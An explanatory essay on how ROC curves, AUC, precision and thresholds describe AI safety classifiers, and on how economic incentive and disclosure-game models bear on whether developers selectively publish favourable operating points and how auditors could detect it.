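# Selective reporting of ROC curves and AUC for AI safety classifiers, and how auditors can detect it

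## Thresholds, ROC curves and AUC for a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that scores prompts, responses or conversations for harmfulness, so that a system can block or review those that score above a set threshold. The developer usually also tests the classifier and decides which results to publish. Economists have models of how incentives and private information shape the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Do those models predict that a developer will publish only the results that make its classifier look good, and could an auditor tell if it did?

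The answer needs some vocabulary, most of it from radar engineering and medicine.

### From a score to an operating point

A safety classifier's raw output is a score for each item, higher for items that look more harmful. Even classifiers that are language models answering only "safe" or "unsafe" have scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured the probability the model gave each word and used the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

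To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags an item. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers often call it recall, and medical papers call it sensitivity. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, which is one minus specificity in medical terms. An operating point is the pair of FPR and TPR that one threshold produces.

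Both the TPR and the FPR matter, because lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it. A classifier that flags everything has a TPR of 100%, but its FPR is also 100%. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly warn in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that a defence against deepfake fraud could prevent nearly every attack by intervening in every interaction, so nobody should report its prevention rate alone.

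The same classifier can perform very differently at two thresholds. Chegini and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open language model from Meta, to write out its reasoning before judging safety. Averaged over nine test sets, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items (the TPR) and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones (the FPR) at its default threshold of 0.5. When they tightened the threshold to keep the FPR at or below 1%, the TPR fell to 13.8%. The model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so many of its mistakes were as confident as its correct answers, and a stricter threshold could not separate the two. The lower TPR is more relevant for many products, because a classifier that flags 10% of benign queries gets in the way of millions of users. Chegini and colleagues put the FPR that real deployments need at "often below 1%".

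Where a classifier's threshold should be set depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and developers choose differently for different products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For several of the systems tested, the threshold was set so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic accepted more false alarms. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin", under which it set the classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were likely benign. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and the company expected many false positives as a result.

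### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's TPR against its FPR at every possible threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. The curve of a classifier that guesses at random follows the diagonal between those corners, because it flags harmful and benign items at the same rate. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first and passes close to the top left corner, where a classifier would flag every harmful item and no benign ones.

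AUC, also written AUROC or ROC-AUC, is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half.

*Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, includes a four-item example small enough to check both meanings of AUC by hand. We can label the items scoring 0.1 and 0.4 benign and those scoring 0.35 and 0.8 harmful. The harmful item has the higher score in three of the four possible harmful-benign pairs, the exception being 0.35 and 0.4, so the AUC is 0.75. Lowering the threshold traces the ROC curve. At 0.8 the classifier flags one of the two harmful items and nothing benign, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of zero. At 0.4 it flags its first benign item, which raises the FPR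 to 50%. The TPR reaches 100% at 0.35, and the FPR reaches 100% at 0.1. The curve therefore has a height of 0.5 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

The pairwise definition of AUC uses only the order of the scores, not a threshold, so doubling every score would not change the AUC. This makes AUC convenient for comparing classifiers whose scores are on different scales. But a deployed system needs a threshold to decide whether to allow or block a given message. The scikit-learn user guide compares two versions of one classifier, one with a tuned threshold and one with the default. They have the same scores and therefore the same ROC curve, but they make different decisions. AUC summarizes the whole curve, including parts where nobody would operate a product, and curves with quite different shapes can have the same AUC.

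### An example classifier

In an invented example, a classifier's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for benign items and mean 2.326 for harmful items, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 1% of the time. Half of the harmful items score above the threshold, because it is also the mean of their scores.

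The AUC follows from the pairwise definition. Subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one, and the difference is normal with mean 2.326 and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2.326}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.645) = 0.95,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The TPR at a threshold $t$ is $\Phi(2.326 - t)$, which gives these operating points:

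| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 75% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 85% |

All four rows describe the same classifier, which has an AUC of 0.95. By citing different rows, a developer could truthfully claim that it catches 85% of harmful items, and a critic that it misses 78% of them.

Real scores are usually messier than those in this example. At an FPR of 1%, the example classifier catches half of the harmful items, whereas the fine-tuned model in the Apple study caught fewer than one in seven.

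### Prevalence and precision

TPR is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and FPR is the share of benign items that it flags, so neither depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Reviewers' workload, however, depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. At an FPR of 1%, the example classifier flags about 50 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Reviewers would open about 200 flagged conversations for each harmful one they found.

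A prevalence that low is realistic for at least some of what developers look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The company compares detecting such messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. These estimates cover signs of distress, and the rate of deliberate misuse may well be different.

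Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019), whose work on incentives and information in ROC analysis prompted the question at the start, derive it from Bayes' law. With $\pi$ for prevalence,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Many developers report precision, or values calculated from it, instead of metrics from the ROC curve. One such value is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold (twice their product divided by their sum). The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and some papers also report the area under it.

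These figures all change with the prevalence in the test set, which is usually very different from the prevalence in real traffic. The next table shows the example classifier's results on the million conversations and then on a balanced test set, which is half harmful and half benign.

| FPR | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision in traffic | Precision on a balanced set | F1 on a balanced set |
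|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 1,000 | 2.2% | 99.6% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 75 | 50,000 | 0.15% | 93.8% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 85 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 89.5% | 0.87 |

At an FPR of 1%, the same classifier with the same threshold has a precision of 98% on the balanced set and 0.5% in traffic. On the balanced set, the last of the four rows has the highest F1. In traffic the order reverses, with an F1 of about 0.04 in the first row and below 0.002 in the last. Someone who chose a threshold by its F1 on balanced data would therefore pick the row with the most false alarms.

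*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), handles this well. It reports precision on balanced sets, warns that such figures overstate precision in deployment, and adds precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The added figures are pessimistic, since they use the low end of the confidence interval for TPR and the high end for FPR. But even the lowest of those prevalences is a hundred times the one in the example. At 1% prevalence and an FPR of 1%, the example classifier would have a precision of about 34%, which a review team might accept.

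Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is least useful when harmful items are rare. On the million conversations, a classifier that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, while the example classifier at an FPR of 1% would be about 99% accurate. Feng and colleagues found the same problem in Chinese data on pregnancies. Doctors' risk assessments predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy, but calling every pregnancy low-risk would have been 95% accurate, because fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal.

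One remedy is to report TPR at a few low, fixed FPRs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies classifiers meant to detect attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, reports TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, alongside the areas under both curves. The stated reason is that benign prompts dominate realistic traffic, so even a modest FPR can make a safeguard unusable.

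When nearly all traffic is benign, the share of traffic that a classifier flags (its flag rate) is close to its FPR, and a developer can measure it without labelling any conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its FPR there could not have been much above 0.05%. The flag rate does not determine the TPR, however. At the same flag rate, the example classifier would catch about 17 of the 100 harmful conversations, while a better classifier might catch nearly all of them.

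### What the developer has and what the reader gets

After a test, the developer has the score and label (harmful or benign) of every item, which are enough to compute every metric defined above. Readers of the published results get a summary, such as an AUC, an F1 score or a single operating point. A reader who knows only that the AUC is 0.95 cannot recover the TPR at an FPR of 1% without assuming something about the shape of the curve, as the example does with its normal distributions. A printed ROC curve is hard to read at low FPRs, because on a plot ten centimetres wide, every FPR below 1% falls within the first millimetre.

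Anyone who has computed an AUC can compute every operating point on the same data with almost no extra work. To get the whole curve, a developer sorts the items by score, goes down the list from the top, and keeps a running count of the harmful and benign items passed. Each step gives an operating point. The scikit-learn function that returns the AUC first calls another function that computes the ROC curve as lists of FPRs, TPRs and thresholds. It then discards the thresholds and returns only the area under the curve. A line or two of extra code would print the TPR at an FPR of 1%. An AUC can also be computed from the ranks of the scores without tracing the curve, but this requires the same scores and labels. A developer that publishes only the AUC therefore cannot claim that reporting the operating points would have been too much work.

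It might argue that the rest was too noisy to report. With 1,000 benign items in the test set, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm, so a single mislabelled item could move the threshold a long way. When the test set is this small, it is fair to be wary of the first row of the table. Even an FPR of 1% would give only ten false alarms, which is still a rough basis for an estimate. With 100,000 benign items, there would be 100 false alarms even at 0.1%, and the argument would be hard to defend.

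## What the incentive and information models of ROC analysis predict

A developer that has every score and label can pick any threshold, and its choice may not be the one the public would make. Feng and colleagues studied how incentives and information affect such choices in their 2019 paper, *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves*. Their decision makers are doctors, but the reasoning applies to anyone who must flag some cases and pass others.

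Researchers who test a medical algorithm often plot its ROC curve and mark the doctors' average FPR and TPR as a single point on the same plot. When that point lies below the curve, the algorithm can match the doctors' FPR with a higher TPR, and researchers tend to conclude that it judges risk better than the doctors do. Feng and colleagues caution that the doctors may judge risk just as well but disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Such disagreement, called incentive heterogeneity, can push their average below the curve. Doctors may also know things about a patient that are missing from the algorithm's data, a form of information asymmetry that can put them above the curve.

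### The best threshold for given costs

Suppose that letting a harmful item through costs $C_M$, flagging a benign one costs $C_F$, and correct decisions cost nothing. With $\pi$ for prevalence, the expected cost per item is

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\;C_F.$$

Lowering the threshold a little raises both rates a little. Each unit of extra TPR saves $\pi C_M$, and each unit of extra FPR costs $(1-\pi) C_F$. It pays to keep lowering the threshold until the saving no longer exceeds the cost, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

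$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

This slope is steep when harms are rare, which calls for a strict threshold near the bottom left of the plot, and shallow when misses are costly, which calls for a lenient one. If the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, only one point has the required slope. Real curves can have dents, so several points may have that slope, and someone then has to compare their costs.

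An equivalent rule for single items is to flag an item if its probability of being harmful exceeds $c = C_F/(C_F + C_M)$. Feng and colleagues derive this cutoff correctly. But in their Lemma A.1, which proves that the best possible ROC curve gets steadily flatter, they give the slope as $c/(1-c)$, which equals $C_F/C_M$ and omits the factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$. The proof still works because this factor is constant along the curve, but using the printed slope to choose a threshold for rare harms would give a badly wrong result. With a prevalence of 0.01% and a miss as costly as 9,999 false alarms, the example classifier would flag 99.7% of benign items at the threshold given by the printed slope, compared with 12.2% at the correct one.

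*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same four authors, gives the full formula for expected cost, and the correct slope follows from it. Medical researchers use the corrected rule. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies it to cutoffs for a liver stiffness test, replacing the two costs with the harm and benefit of treatment.

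For the example classifier, the slope at a threshold $t$ is the density of harmful scores at $t$ divided by the density of benign scores there, which equals $e^{2.326t - 2.705}$. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 9,999. If the public considers one miss as bad as 9,999 false alarms, the slope at the public's best threshold is 1. If the developer considers a miss only a tenth as bad as the public does, perhaps because misses mostly hurt strangers while false alarms annoy its customers, the slope at the developer's best threshold is 10.

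| | Public's choice | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that equal one miss | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Slope of the curve | 1 | 10 |
| Threshold | 1.16 | 2.15 |
| FPR | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| TPR | 87.8% | 56.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | 88 | 57 |
| False alarms in a million conversations | 122,000 | 16,000 |

Both thresholds are points on the same curve, so the AUC is 0.95 whichever one is used. The developer chose correctly by its own standards. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the errors at the developer's threshold add up to the equivalent of about 59,000 false alarms per million conversations, compared with 135,000 at the public's threshold. If a miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms, the totals are about 447,000 at the developer's threshold and 245,000 at the public's.

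An observer who knows the curve and the prevalence can run this calculation backwards, using an operating point to work out how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic cell-free circulating microRNAs for breast cancer detection* does this for the cutoffs in published studies, to estimate how bad the researchers implicitly considered a missed cancer. For the example classifier, an FPR of 0.1% implies that a miss is as bad as about 110 false alarms. The figure is about 670 at an FPR of 1%, 3,300 at 5% and 7,600 at 10%.

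These estimates depend heavily on the assumed prevalence. If it were 0.05% rather than 0.01%, each figure would be about a fifth as large. The calculation also assumes that the developer weighed false positives against false negatives when setting the threshold, but they may have left it at a default such as 0.5.

Default rules for choosing a threshold also imply a cost ratio. A common rule in medicine is to maximize Youden's index, which is TPR minus FPR. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so for the example classifier it gives the public's threshold. But if the prevalence were 1%, the same threshold would be right only for someone who considered a miss as bad as 99 false alarms. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* makes this objection to using the index by default, and recommends that researchers state their cost ratio instead. The same advice would suit developers,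 since others can dispute a stated ratio.

### Why pooled results can fall below the curve

Suppose the developer runs the example classifier in two equally large products with the same mix of traffic, using the public's threshold in one and the developer's in the other. Pooled over both, the FPR is 6.9% and the TPR is 72.3%. A single threshold with an FPR of 6.9% would have caught 80.0% of harmful items. The pooled point is therefore 7.7 percentage points below the curve, although each product's point is on it.

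The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Averaging two points on a curve gives a point on the straight line between them, and a curve that gets steadily flatter lies above that line. The average also falls below the curve for any larger number of decision makers, as long as their thresholds differ. A group of doctors who all judge risk perfectly can therefore look worse on average than a machine that judges it equally well. A developer that compared its classifier's curve with the average of its human reviewers could benefit from the same effect without misreporting anything.

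The inequality applies when every decision maker has the same mix of cases, as the follow-up states. With different mixes, the pooled point can land on either side of the curve. Suppose the product with the public's more lenient threshold gets 90% of the harmful conversations but only 10% of the benign ones. The pooled FPR is then 2.6% and the pooled TPR 84.7%, while a single threshold with an FPR of 2.6% would catch only 65% of harmful conversations. Being stricter where harm is rarer is not improper, but the pooled figures look better than the classifier's curve and describe neither product.

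Feng and colleagues prove in Lemma A.2 that a single decision maker can also fall below the curve if their threshold varies from case to case. They compare the decision maker with a fixed threshold that has the same FPR. Cases flagged only by the fixed threshold all have risk above its cutoff, while cases flagged only by the decision maker are all at or below it. Because the FPRs are equal, both sets contain the same number of benign cases, so the riskier set must contain more harmful ones. The fixed threshold therefore has the higher TPR.

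Feng and colleagues suggest that this could happen with the age of a couple planning a pregnancy. The risk of a birth defect rises with age, but doctors may be especially reluctant to discourage an older couple who would have had a healthy child. If their threshold for flagging a couple rises faster with age than the risk, they will flag younger couples and pass older ones.

The effect can be large. In an invented example in the follow-up, risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the decision maker knows each case's risk exactly. The threshold is 0 for the safest quarter of cases, 1 for the riskiest quarter, and rises linearly in between. The decision maker therefore flags exactly the cases with risk below one half. The TPR is 25% and the FPR is 75%, far worse than guessing. (The paper gives 1/8 and 3/8, which are shares of all cases rather than of harmful and benign cases respectively.)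 An observer who saw only these rates would probably call the decision maker incompetent.

Safety classifiers' thresholds can vary in this way. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, it in effect set a far lower threshold for biology than for most other topics. That may well have been sensible, given how bad a miss in biology could be. But a single TPR and FPR pooled across topics would hide the difference, and could make the system look worse than one with a uniform threshold.

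*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further, and argues that the TPR and FPR are irrelevant to choosing a treatment. A doctor needs the probability that this patient is ill and a cutoff that reflects this patient's welfare, whereas the two rates are calculated from patients whose condition is already known. This argument is too strong when the costs are the same for every case, because the expected cost above then depends on the classifier only through its TPR and FPR, once the prevalence is known. The objection is right when the costs differ between cases, since two classifiers could have identical rates while one misses insults and the other misses instructions for making a weapon.

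### Decision makers who see more than the machine

In all of these examples, the decision maker and the machine have the same information. Feng and colleagues also consider a doctor who notices something that is not in the data, such as a patient's complexion. If the doctor uses all the information correctly and applies one threshold, their result lies above the machine's ROC curve (Lemma A.5). The extra information cannot make the doctor's best available result worse, because they could ignore it and do exactly what the machine does. If it would change some of their decisions, it makes that result better.

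A human reviewer who can see an account's history might have this kind of advantage over a classifier that scores one conversation at a time. Suppose the history gives a second score that is as informative as the classifier's and independent of it among harmful conversations and among benign ones. Someone who added the two scores could catch 83% of harmful conversations at an FPR of 1%, compared with 50% for the classifier alone.

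Extra information helps only people who use it well. A doctor with more information than the machine can still end up below its curve by reading too much into irrelevant details. If the machine's risk estimates are correct, a point reliably above its curve shows that the decision maker had information the machine didn't. A point below the curve could come from bad judgement, a threshold that varies, or both.

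### Doctors and birth defects in China

Feng and colleagues tested these ideas on data from free pre-pregnancy check-ups in the Chinese province of Henan in 2014 and 2015. The data cover 192,551 couples and 1,526 doctors. For each couple, they include 282 features, the doctor's assessment and the outcome of the pregnancy. Doctors rated about 20% of the couples as high-risk, although only 2.2% had an adverse outcome. This suggests that the doctors considered a miss much worse than a false alarm.

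A neural network trained to predict the outcomes had an AUC of 0.677, and the doctors' average point lay well below its curve. The doctors have no AUC because they gave verdicts rather than scores. To get a second curve, Feng and colleagues trained a network to imitate the doctors' verdicts and used its scores to predict the outcomes. This second network had an AUC of 0.533, barely better than guessing.

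The imitation was much better at predicting what the doctors would say, with an AUC of 0.828, but it was far from perfect. Feng and colleagues conclude that doctors had different thresholds or relied on something outside the data. An imperfect network could also be part of the explanation.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a sign that varying thresholds could account for the doctors' poor average. They removed the doctors whose results fell below the machine's curve and split the remaining cases into 3,597 where the couple had no earlier bad pregnancy outcome and 490 where they had one. The doctors' average was on or slightly above the machine's curve in each group, but below it for the two groups combined.

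This illustrates the theory well, but it is weak evidence about doctors in general. The remaining cases make up about 2% of the data. Feng and colleagues had already removed the doctors who did worse than the machine, so they were unlikely to find the others doing much worse than it in either group. The smaller group also has only 490 couples. At the overall rate of 2.2%, they would have had about 11 adverse outcomes, so a single birth would move the doctors' TPR by nine percentage points. The true number of adverse outcomes is probably higher, given these couples' history, but the TPR estimate would still be rough.

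A couple's history helps to predict the outcome, so the machine can use it to rank couples across the two groups. This can raise its combined curve above the separate ones, which would explain some of the reversal even if the doctors' thresholds did not depend on history.

The follow-up uses nationwide data and accounts more carefully for chance. Feng and colleagues selected the 584 doctors with the most patients, more than 300 each, and trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with an AUC of 0.685. The doctors varied widely in how readily they flagged a pregnancy, with a mean FPR of 23.6% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

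A doctor's observed rates only estimate that doctor's long-run performance, so a point slightly below the curve could be bad luck. In the follow-up, the machine replaced a doctor only if some point on its curve had at least a 95% probability of being better on both rates. It replaced 269 doctors, or 46.1%. On held-out cases, this raised the overall TPR from 22.6% to 33.2% and lowered the FPR from 20.7% to 18.6%.

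The burden of proof made a large difference. When Feng and colleagues instead used the machine by default and kept only the doctors who were demonstrably better, six or seven of the 584 remained. Most of the doctors who passed the first test did so only because the data were not clear enough to show that they were worse than the machine.

The follow-up also adds the assumption that each doctor applies one threshold to all of their patients. This rules out the variation between cases that the 2019 paper claimed to find evidence for. Feng and colleagues need the assumption because, without it, any point below the curve could be justified by some set of costs, so a low point would never be evidence of poor judgement. As a partial check, they looked at whether doctors with high FPRs tended to have riskier patients, and found no strong evidence that they did. But comparing doctors cannot show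 whether one doctor applies different thresholds to different patients. An auditor with case-by-case data can test for this directly.

One experiment in the follow-up illustrates the averaging result clearly. Feng and colleagues replaced all 584 doctors with the same machine, using a different threshold for each doctor. The pooled result still fell below the machine's own curve. The model and its information were the same throughout, so the gap is not evidence about the quality of the machine's judgement.

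Thresholds can also differ because skill differs. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu attribute much of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia diagnosis rates to skill. Radiologists seem to regard missing a case as worse than treating a healthy patient, so the less skilled ones diagnose more people to be safe, according to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study.

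The same thing can happen with classifiers. A weaker version of the example classifier, with means 1.5 apart instead of 2.326, has an AUC of about 0.86. With the public's costs, its best threshold gives an FPR of 22.7%, compared with 12.2% for the better classifier. Someone who saw only the two FPRs might think the weaker classifier's developer cared more about misses, even though both developers had the same priorities.

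Chan, Gentzkow and Yu separate radiologists' skill from their preferences by using cases assigned more or less at random, so that each radiologist sees a similar mix of patients. The equivalent for safety classifiers would be to run them on the same test set at several thresholds.

### What follows for developers

The models predict that developers who bear different harms from misses and false alarms will deploy different thresholds. If a developer bears less of the harm from misses than the public does, but the same harm from false alarms, it will choose a stricter threshold for flagging than the public would. A developer can do this without being dishonest, and a published AUC would not reveal it. Results pooled over several products would not reveal it either, because many combinations of thresholds can produce the same average.

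A single operating point also isn't enough to work out how the developer arrived at it. An FPR of 6.9% and a TPR of 72.3% might come from the example classifier pooled over two thresholds, as above, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.93 and one threshold would give the same rates. An outsider who assumed a single threshold and used it to infer how the developer weighed errors would conclude that the developer considered one miss as bad as about 4,000 false alarms, which matches neither threshold in the example. Poor rates might reflect a poor classifier or a good one whose developer has unusual priorities, and an outsider can't tell which from the two rates alone.

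These models don't predict whether developers will omit unflattering results, because nobody in them reports results to anyone. A doctor decides whom to flag and cares only about the resulting misses and false alarms, not about what patients, regulators or customers believe about the doctor. A developer with the same preferences would be indifferent between publishing its whole ROC curve and publishing nothing. Preferring a strict threshold would give it no reason to hide that threshold unless someone would react badly to seeing it.

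In the 2019 paper, "information asymmetry" means that the doctor knows more than the machine about a patient. This knowledge improves decisions about individual cases and can put the doctor above the ROC curve. The paper does not cover the asymmetry in disclosure, where the developer knows more than readers about the classifier. That knowledge does not improve decisions, but it lets the developer choose which facts readers see.

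A reward for good results changes developers' incentives, but is not enough by itself to make them omit results. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models a health agency that rewards hospitals according to a quality metric but knows less about their patients than they do. If the metric is the average outcome of treated patients, a hospital does best by treating only the type of patient with the best expected outcome, even if others would benefit more. Wang and colleagues cite evidence of something similar in New York, where the health department published hospitals' mortality rates and severely ill patients fared worse.

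The hospitals in this model distort the metric by selecting patients, much as a developer could by choosing an easy test set. They cannot withhold a bad result, because the agency sees which patients were treated and their outcomes. A model can predict omission only if its developer gains from readers' good opinion and can withhold true results from them, as in economists' disclosure games.

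## When a developer gains by leaving operating points out

In a disclosure game, a sender has information that a receiver wants. The sender can stay silent but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever it states. Here the sender is the developer, and the receiver is anyone who reads its results, such as a customer or a regulator. The developer wants readers to think well of its classifier, so it might try selective disclosure, which means publishing true results while withholding others that would change readers' judgement. The best-known result about disclosure games implies that the developer would gain nothing by doing so.

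### Why silence should collapse

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a box has no label, buyers can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume that a box holds the fewest apples its label allows, so the seller does best to state the exact number. Economists call this argument unravelling.

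Now suppose there are four types of developer, all equally common, whose classifiers have a TPR of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% at an FPR of 1%. Readers know this but can't tell which type a given developer is. Each developer knows its own TPR and wants readers' estimate of it to be as high as possible.

If nobody publishes, readers' best estimate for each developer is the average, 60%. The developers at 70% and 90% gain by publishing, so they do. Readers then know that a silent developer is at 30% or 50%, and their estimate for it falls to 40%. Now the developer at 50% gains by publishing too.

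| Silent developers | Readers' estimate for them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 60% | 70% and 90% |
| 30%, 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | Nobody |

At the end, readers know every developer's TPR, even if one developer has published nothing. The same happens with other numbers, because in any silent group whose members have different results, the best member is above the group's average and would rather publish.

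*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the same result without going through the steps. A developer whose report left readers with too low an estimate would publish the exact figure instead, so readers' estimates are never too low. Rational readers' estimates are also right on average, so they can't be too high either, and a developer gains nothing by hiding results.

The argument holds even without competition or repeat business. Grossman assumes a monopolist that sells to each buyer only once, since that seller has the most reason to mislead. But the argument depends on four conditions that can each fail: readers know that the developer has the result, publication is free, the developer is able to show everything, and readers assume the worst when the developer leaves a result out.

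Readers must also be able to check what the developer publishes. Grossman assumes they can do this for free after the sale. Customers of a safety classifier will hear about false alarms from annoyed users, but they may never notice most of the misses. For products whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty under which the seller pays if the product breaks down. Buyers then treat anything less than full coverage as a sign of poor quality. This works for cars because the owner knows when a car has broken down. A developer could offer a similar warranty for false alarms, but under a warranty against misses, it would pay only for those that somebody discovered.

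### When the developer may have no result

Silence is less damning if the developer might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives this as one of two theories of why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the idea. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

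Suppose a share $q$ of developers have not measured their TPR at an FPR of 1%, and that this has nothing to do with how good their classifiers are. Their average is then 60%. If the developers that have measured 30% and 50% also stay silent, readers' estimate for a silent developer is

$$\frac{60q + \frac{1-q}{4}(30 + 50)}{q + \frac{1-q}{2}}\ \text{percent}.$$

When half of developers have not measured, readers' estimate for a silent developer is about 53%. Unravelling stops halfway, because the developer at 50% would lose three points by publishing and stays silent, while the developer at 70% would gain 17 and publishes. Developers that have not measured are also harmed, because they cannot prove it and readers lower their estimate for them from 60% to 53%.

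How much a developer gains by hiding a poor result depends on what share of developers have no result to publish. If less than a third had none, the developer at 50% would publish. If a tenth had none, only the developer at 30% would hide its result, and readers would put silent developers at about 39%, nine points above that developer's true figure.

However, a developer can't easily claim ignorance about most of the ROC curve, because readers know that a developer with an AUC can get the operating points from the same data. For these points $q$ is practically zero, so withholding them should fail as it does in the apple example.

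The exception is very low FPRs, where a developer with few benign items can reasonably say that it has no usable estimate. Malware researchers face a similar problem, because a threshold chosen to meet an FPR target may miss that target on new files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) scores each detector on its TPR minus a penalty for exceeding the target, where the penalty is the excess FPR divided by the target. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an actual FPR of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if the target was 0.01%. Malware researchers therefore still report results at low FPRs, though the noise calls for care. A developer that leaves them out because of noise can at least publish the number of benign items, so that readers can judge whether noise justifies the omission.

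A developer can also choose not to run a test. But if it can withhold a bad result, the test costs it only the money to run it, so readers can expect it to have run any cheap test. "We haven't tested that" is much more believable when the test requires collecting and labelling a large new set of conversations, which can be expensive.

### When publishing has a cost

Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. As Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, revealing information lowers the firm's value by a fixed amount, perhaps because competitors can use it. The manager therefore reveals only results above some cutoff.

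In the four-developer example, suppose publishing costs a developer as much as 15 points of readers' estimate. Starting from complete silence, the developer at 90% gains 30 points by publishing, which is worth the cost. Readers' estimate for the rest drops to 50%, which makes it worthwhile for the developer at 70% to publish as well. The estimate then drops to 40%. The developer at 50% could gain only ten points by publishing, so it stays silent and unravelling stops there. (If readers had instead expected only the worst developer to stay silent, their estimate would have been 30%, and the developer at 50% would have published. Both outcomes are stable.)

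Publishing a few more numbers takes little effort, but a developer could plausibly worry that they would help attackers. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores, for instance because its weights are public, could use a published threshold to learn how low a score they need. Attackers could use the deployed TPR to estimate how often they would succeed, and a TPR for each topic to find where the defences are weakest. These are real reasons to keep such figures from the public, though not necessarily from an auditor.

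Security concerns don't justify withholding a ROC curve that has no threshold labels. Such a curve shows which combinations of FPR and TPR the classifier can reach, but not which one the developer uses. Attackers could try to locate the deployed point by sending benign queries and counting how many the system blocks, but they would learn more by trying harmful queries. Anthropic has published the flag rates of several classifiers that guard against help with weapons, so some disclosure of this kind is evidently tolerable.

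Readers usually can't tell how much a developer stands to lose by publishing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models all the reasons for withholding as a random cost of disclosure, which can also be a benefit and which only the sender (here, the developer) knows. If security concerns rule out publication for half of developers, whatever their TPR, and don't affect the other half, the arithmetic is the same as when half had not measured. Readers estimate a silent developer's TPR at 53%, and developers with mediocre classifiers and no security concerns can stay silent because readers can't distinguish them from those that have such concerns.

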